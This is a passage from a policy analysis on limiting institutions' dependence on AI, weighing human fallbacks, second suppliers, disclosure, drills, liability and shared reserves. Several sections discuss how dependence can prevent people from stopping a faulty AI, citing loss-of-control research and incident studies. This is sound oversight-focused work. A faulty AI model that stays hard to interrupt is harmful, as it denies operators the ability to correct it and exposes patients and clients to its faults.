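The ceiling is worth its cost when it saves more than £1 million, which means that p must be greater than 2 ÷ (L − 2). This threshold is 20% for a 12-day loss, 10% for 22 days and about 3% for 62 days. A 19-day loss, the length of the Fable 5 suspension, would have to happen more than once every eight and a half years. The ceiling is never worth its cost for one-day losses, however often they happen.

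A second AI supplier is often a better purchase than a human fallback. Suppose the yearly chance of a 22-day loss is 20%, and a second supplier costs £200,000 a year and covers four-fifths of these losses. It would prevent an average of £1.6 million of harm a year. The chance of a loss would fall to 4%, so adding the human fallback would save only £400,000 and still cost £1 million. The objection that other AI systems are a better backup than staff is therefore right when most losses affect one provider at a time. The agency should pay for staff as well only if losses that stop both suppliers are long or frequent enough to justify the cost.

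The result also depends on whose losses count. If each day of failure costs landlords, charities and other agencies a further £500,000, the fallback saves twice as much and breaks even at a 5% chance of a 22-day loss instead of 10%. At a chance of 7%, an agency that considered only its own losses would reject a fallback that was worthwhile for society as a whole.

The agency should leave catastrophes out of this calculation and consider them separately, because including them could make almost any ceiling seem worth its cost. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing £100 billion adds £10 million to the average yearly loss, ten times the cost of the fallback. Nobody can measure such a chance, and one agency's ceiling would barely change it.

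### When AI is better than people

Where AI is better than people, regular practice on real cases will almost certainly harm some clients, while the outage it prepares for may never happen. Staff can avoid this harm by practising on old cases or in parallel with the AI. Hatmi similarly recommends having employees form their own judgment before they consult the AI. In the simulation, spreading work across vendors cut the worst losses by about 15%, and having employees judge first cut them by more. This mainly requires staff time and several months to redesign the work.

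For some tasks, such as reading every ward patient's vital signs each second, AI exceeds any human, and there is no human competence to preserve. A ceiling that required nurses to match the AI monitor would amount to banning it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) offers a more useful goal, "governable dependence", which means dependence that people can observe, that suits their role and that lets them keep the abilities they still need. They may need to question a system, supervise it or recover from its failure even if they could never do its job. The nurses could practise noticing when a patient's condition contradicts the monitor's readings, and moving the sickest patients to a ward with more staff if the monitor fails.

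An institution should also ask how it knows the AI is better. Social Europe considers AI safe for forecasts that people can check against events each day, but not for drafting the options in a minister's brief, because no later result would show that the wording was wrong. It therefore proposes a boundary, fixed in advance, between tasks that AI may take over and judgments that people must keep. A ceiling on the share of AI-dependent decisions would apply equally to both kinds of work.

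If the AI is clearly better and the service has no reduced form, an institution subject to a ceiling must either allow the dependence or give up the service. Giving up the service could cause more deaths than an occasional failure would. The institution may do better to allow the dependence, record it as irreducible and avoid making other services rely on the same system.

### Rivals without a ceiling

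Park and colleagues estimate that an AI-free workday reduces that day's productivity by about 20%. One such day a week would reduce a firm's weekly output by 4%. If its profit margin were 3% and its costs stayed the same, the firm would make a loss. A rival that skipped the practice could undercut it for years before any failure. Hatmi concludes that without regulation no firm has an incentive to adopt protective measures, because inaction is "individually rational and collectively catastrophic".

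A rule for every firm in a market would remove most of this disadvantage, since all of them would lose output, but it would not help against foreign competitors. Regulators could reduce the loss by applying the rule only to essential services. If these made up a tenth of a firm's work, the AI-free day would reduce its output by 0.4% instead of 4%. Many essential services, such as hospitals, waterworks and benefits offices, also have few foreign rivals.

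The objection is much stronger for exporters and armed forces. Military Times quotes staff and contractors who considered Claude better than the alternatives, and an army that gave up a better tool could be at a disadvantage long before any outage. Two countries could agree to the same ceiling, but each would have trouble checking whether the other's officers could work without AI.

### Being able to afford to stop

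A separate argument for limiting dependence applies even if AI remains available. An institution that cannot work without an AI system cannot stop the system without stopping its own work, even when it has the legal right and the technical means to do so. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) distinguishes technical control, which is whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Control is effective only if these people can also act while stopping the system can still change the outcome.

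In this invented example, a hospital suspects a fault in the AI that decides which patients to treat first. If the fault is real, it harms 20 patients a day. Without a fallback, switching the AI off would harm 10 patients a day through delays. With a practised team, it would harm one. To keep harm as low as possible, the hospital should stop the AI when

chance that the fault is real × 20 > patients harmed each day by stopping.

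Without a fallback, the hospital should wait until it is more than 50% sure of the fault, but with one it should act at anything above 5%. The fallback is therefore valuable even if the AI never has an outage, because it lets the hospital act on early and uncertain evidence. The benefits agency's calculation left this out because it included only losses that the agency did not choose.

The American defence department found it hard to stop using Claude even after deciding to. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*, an internal memo let units apply to keep using it after the six-month phase-out for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists". This only partly supports the argument for ceilings. Some users resisted because they preferred Claude, which is different from being unable to work without it, and the department did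 eventually stop. It was also leaving over a dispute about terms of use, so it had less need to hurry than a hospital whose AI system had a dangerous fault.

There is little systematic evidence of how often dependence prevents a stop. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 incidents, a stop would have been possible if not for a lack of legal authority (506 incidents) or technical capacity (126). The classification has no category for operators who depended on a system too much to stop it, so the study cannot show how common they are. But it suggests that nobody has the power to stop many systems, which a fallback would not fix.

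People may also refuse to stop a system for reasons unrelated to keeping a service running. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists lost revenue, pressure from powerful investors and managers' commitment to projects they have staked their reputations on. A practised team makes stopping less disruptive, but it won't persuade a manager who refuses to admit that the project has failed.

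Whether a backup answers the argument from control depends on why the institution has to stop.

| Backup | The provider fails | One model is faulty | Many AI models share the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model from another provider | Yes | No | No |
| Earlier version on the institution's own computers | Yes | Only if the fault is new | Unlikely |
| Different company's model | Yes, if it has capacity | Only if it lacks the fault | No |
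| Rules engine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practised staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extra copies of a faulty model can make a hazardous process harder to interrupt, because people have more copies to stop. A different company's model is safer, but models often make the same mistakes, and the institution may need weeks to find out whether the second model shares the fault. In the meantime, it would have to keep the first model running or close the service.

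Besides having enough capacity, the rules engine and the staff have to be independent of the suspect AI. A rules engine provides no protection if that AI wrote its rules, and staff provide none if they consult it on their phones.

### Alternatives to a ceiling

The cheapest alternative is disclosure, in which firms would publish which of their services would stop without AI, and for how long. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* suggests that firms also ask whether AI is increasing or decreasing the number of people who genuinely understand their systems. Supervisors could use the answers to decide where to look first. But few customers would choose a bank on this basis, and a firm whose rivals depend on AI just as heavily would feel little pressure to change.

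Compulsory drills produce better evidence, because a firm has to demonstrate its fallback. Shelby would extend the service and tolerance rules that financial firms already follow rather than create separate rules for AI. If a firm also had to fix any weaknesses the drill revealed, the two requirements would achieve most of what a ceiling would for a single service, without anyone having to choose a percentage. Aviation has a weaker version of this. Park and colleagues cite guidance from the American regulator that recommends more manual flying during quiet parts of a flight. They describe it as effectively mandatory practice, although an airline can ignore a recommendation.

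Liability would make firms pay for the harm their failures cause and let them choose how to prevent it. It works poorly when the harm exceeds what a firm can pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a failure has a 1% yearly chance and would cause £300 million of harm, an average of £3 million a year. A firm with £50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only £500,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to buy a £1 million fallback that would prevent all the harm. Compulsory insurance could help, though an insurer whose customers all used the same model might face all their claims at once. Perez also discusses the "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. If courts blamed the clerk who approved the AI's decision, the firm would have less reason to keep a fallback.

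A government could instead maintain public backup capacity, such as trained staff or computers running an open-weight model. Sharing this capacity is cheaper than having each agency keep its own. If ten agencies each need 50 reserve staff and no more than two ever fail at once, a shared pool of 100 can replace 500. But if all ten use the same model and it fails, they need all 500. The shared staff would also have to know each agency's rules and have access to its records. An agency might also cut its own fallback once it could call on the pool.

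A ceiling is hardest to replace when the aim is to limit how many institutions rely on the same model, because none of these alternatives does that directly. For example, ten hospitals of equal size might each have room for a quarter more patients than usual. If a regulator orders them to stop using a faulty model, any hospital that depends on it has to send its patients elsewhere. If two hospitals depend on it, the other eight have just enough room, since 8 × 0.25 = 2. If three do, the other seven can take the patients of only 1.75 hospitals, so the regulator could not stop the model without leaving some patients untreated. A ceiling of two dependent hospitals would let the regulator give the order safely. A third hospital could still adopt the model if it showed in a drill that it could treat its patients without the model.
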